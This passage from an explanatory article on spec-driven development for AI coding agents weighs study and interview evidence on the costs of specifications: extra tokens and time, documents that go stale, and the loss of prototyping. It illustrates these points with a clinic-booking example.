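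Checking that code follows a specification probably matters as much as writing the specification. Canedo cites a study called *CodeSpec*, in which agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks when programs checked their code against the intended architecture, and 43.8% when they had the architecture only as text. The clinic's specification might state that a receptionist cannot read patients' notes. A test that logs in as a receptionist and tries to open a note would catch an agent that ignored this rule.

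### Stale documents and too much planning

Critics of spec-driven development object that software engineers have tried heavy planning before and found that the documents were expensive, went out of date and were hard to connect to the code. Agarwal and colleagues list the same problems from the history of the field and heard about them from current users. One team reported that spec-driven development used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Most interviewees found that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from the improvement in the models over the same period.

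Some experimental evidence supports the worry about rigid processes. Canedo cites a study in which Shafin and colleagues made teams of agents follow the traditional "waterfall" method, finishing each phase of a project before starting the next. This made the code less correct for two of three models. However, the tasks were single components, where planning helps less than it does in a whole application.

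A long specification can also slow people in finding out what they want, because it fixes a design before anyone has seen it. Several of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea. One of them said that people learn what they want to make by making things. Asuka-Bench provides similar evidence, since several rounds of feedback on a first version worked better than one attempt from a full document.

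Current tools partly address this objection because they don't require a plan for the entire product. OpenSpec and Spec Kit start a new specification for each change, and an agent can draft one in minutes. The clinic's owner could build a rough site, try it for an afternoon and then specify the cancellation charge once she knew she wanted one. Up-front planning then takes less work, but the problem of decay remains because a small change can affect rules in several older documents. One participant said that a small change "might be related to 10 other features".

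Often, too, one person does the writing and colleagues save time later. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this may be why individuals liked the method while their teams resisted it. The clinic's owner, by contrast, pays for both the planning and the repairs. But she sees the cost of planning immediately and may not see the cost of a missing rule until a patient complains.
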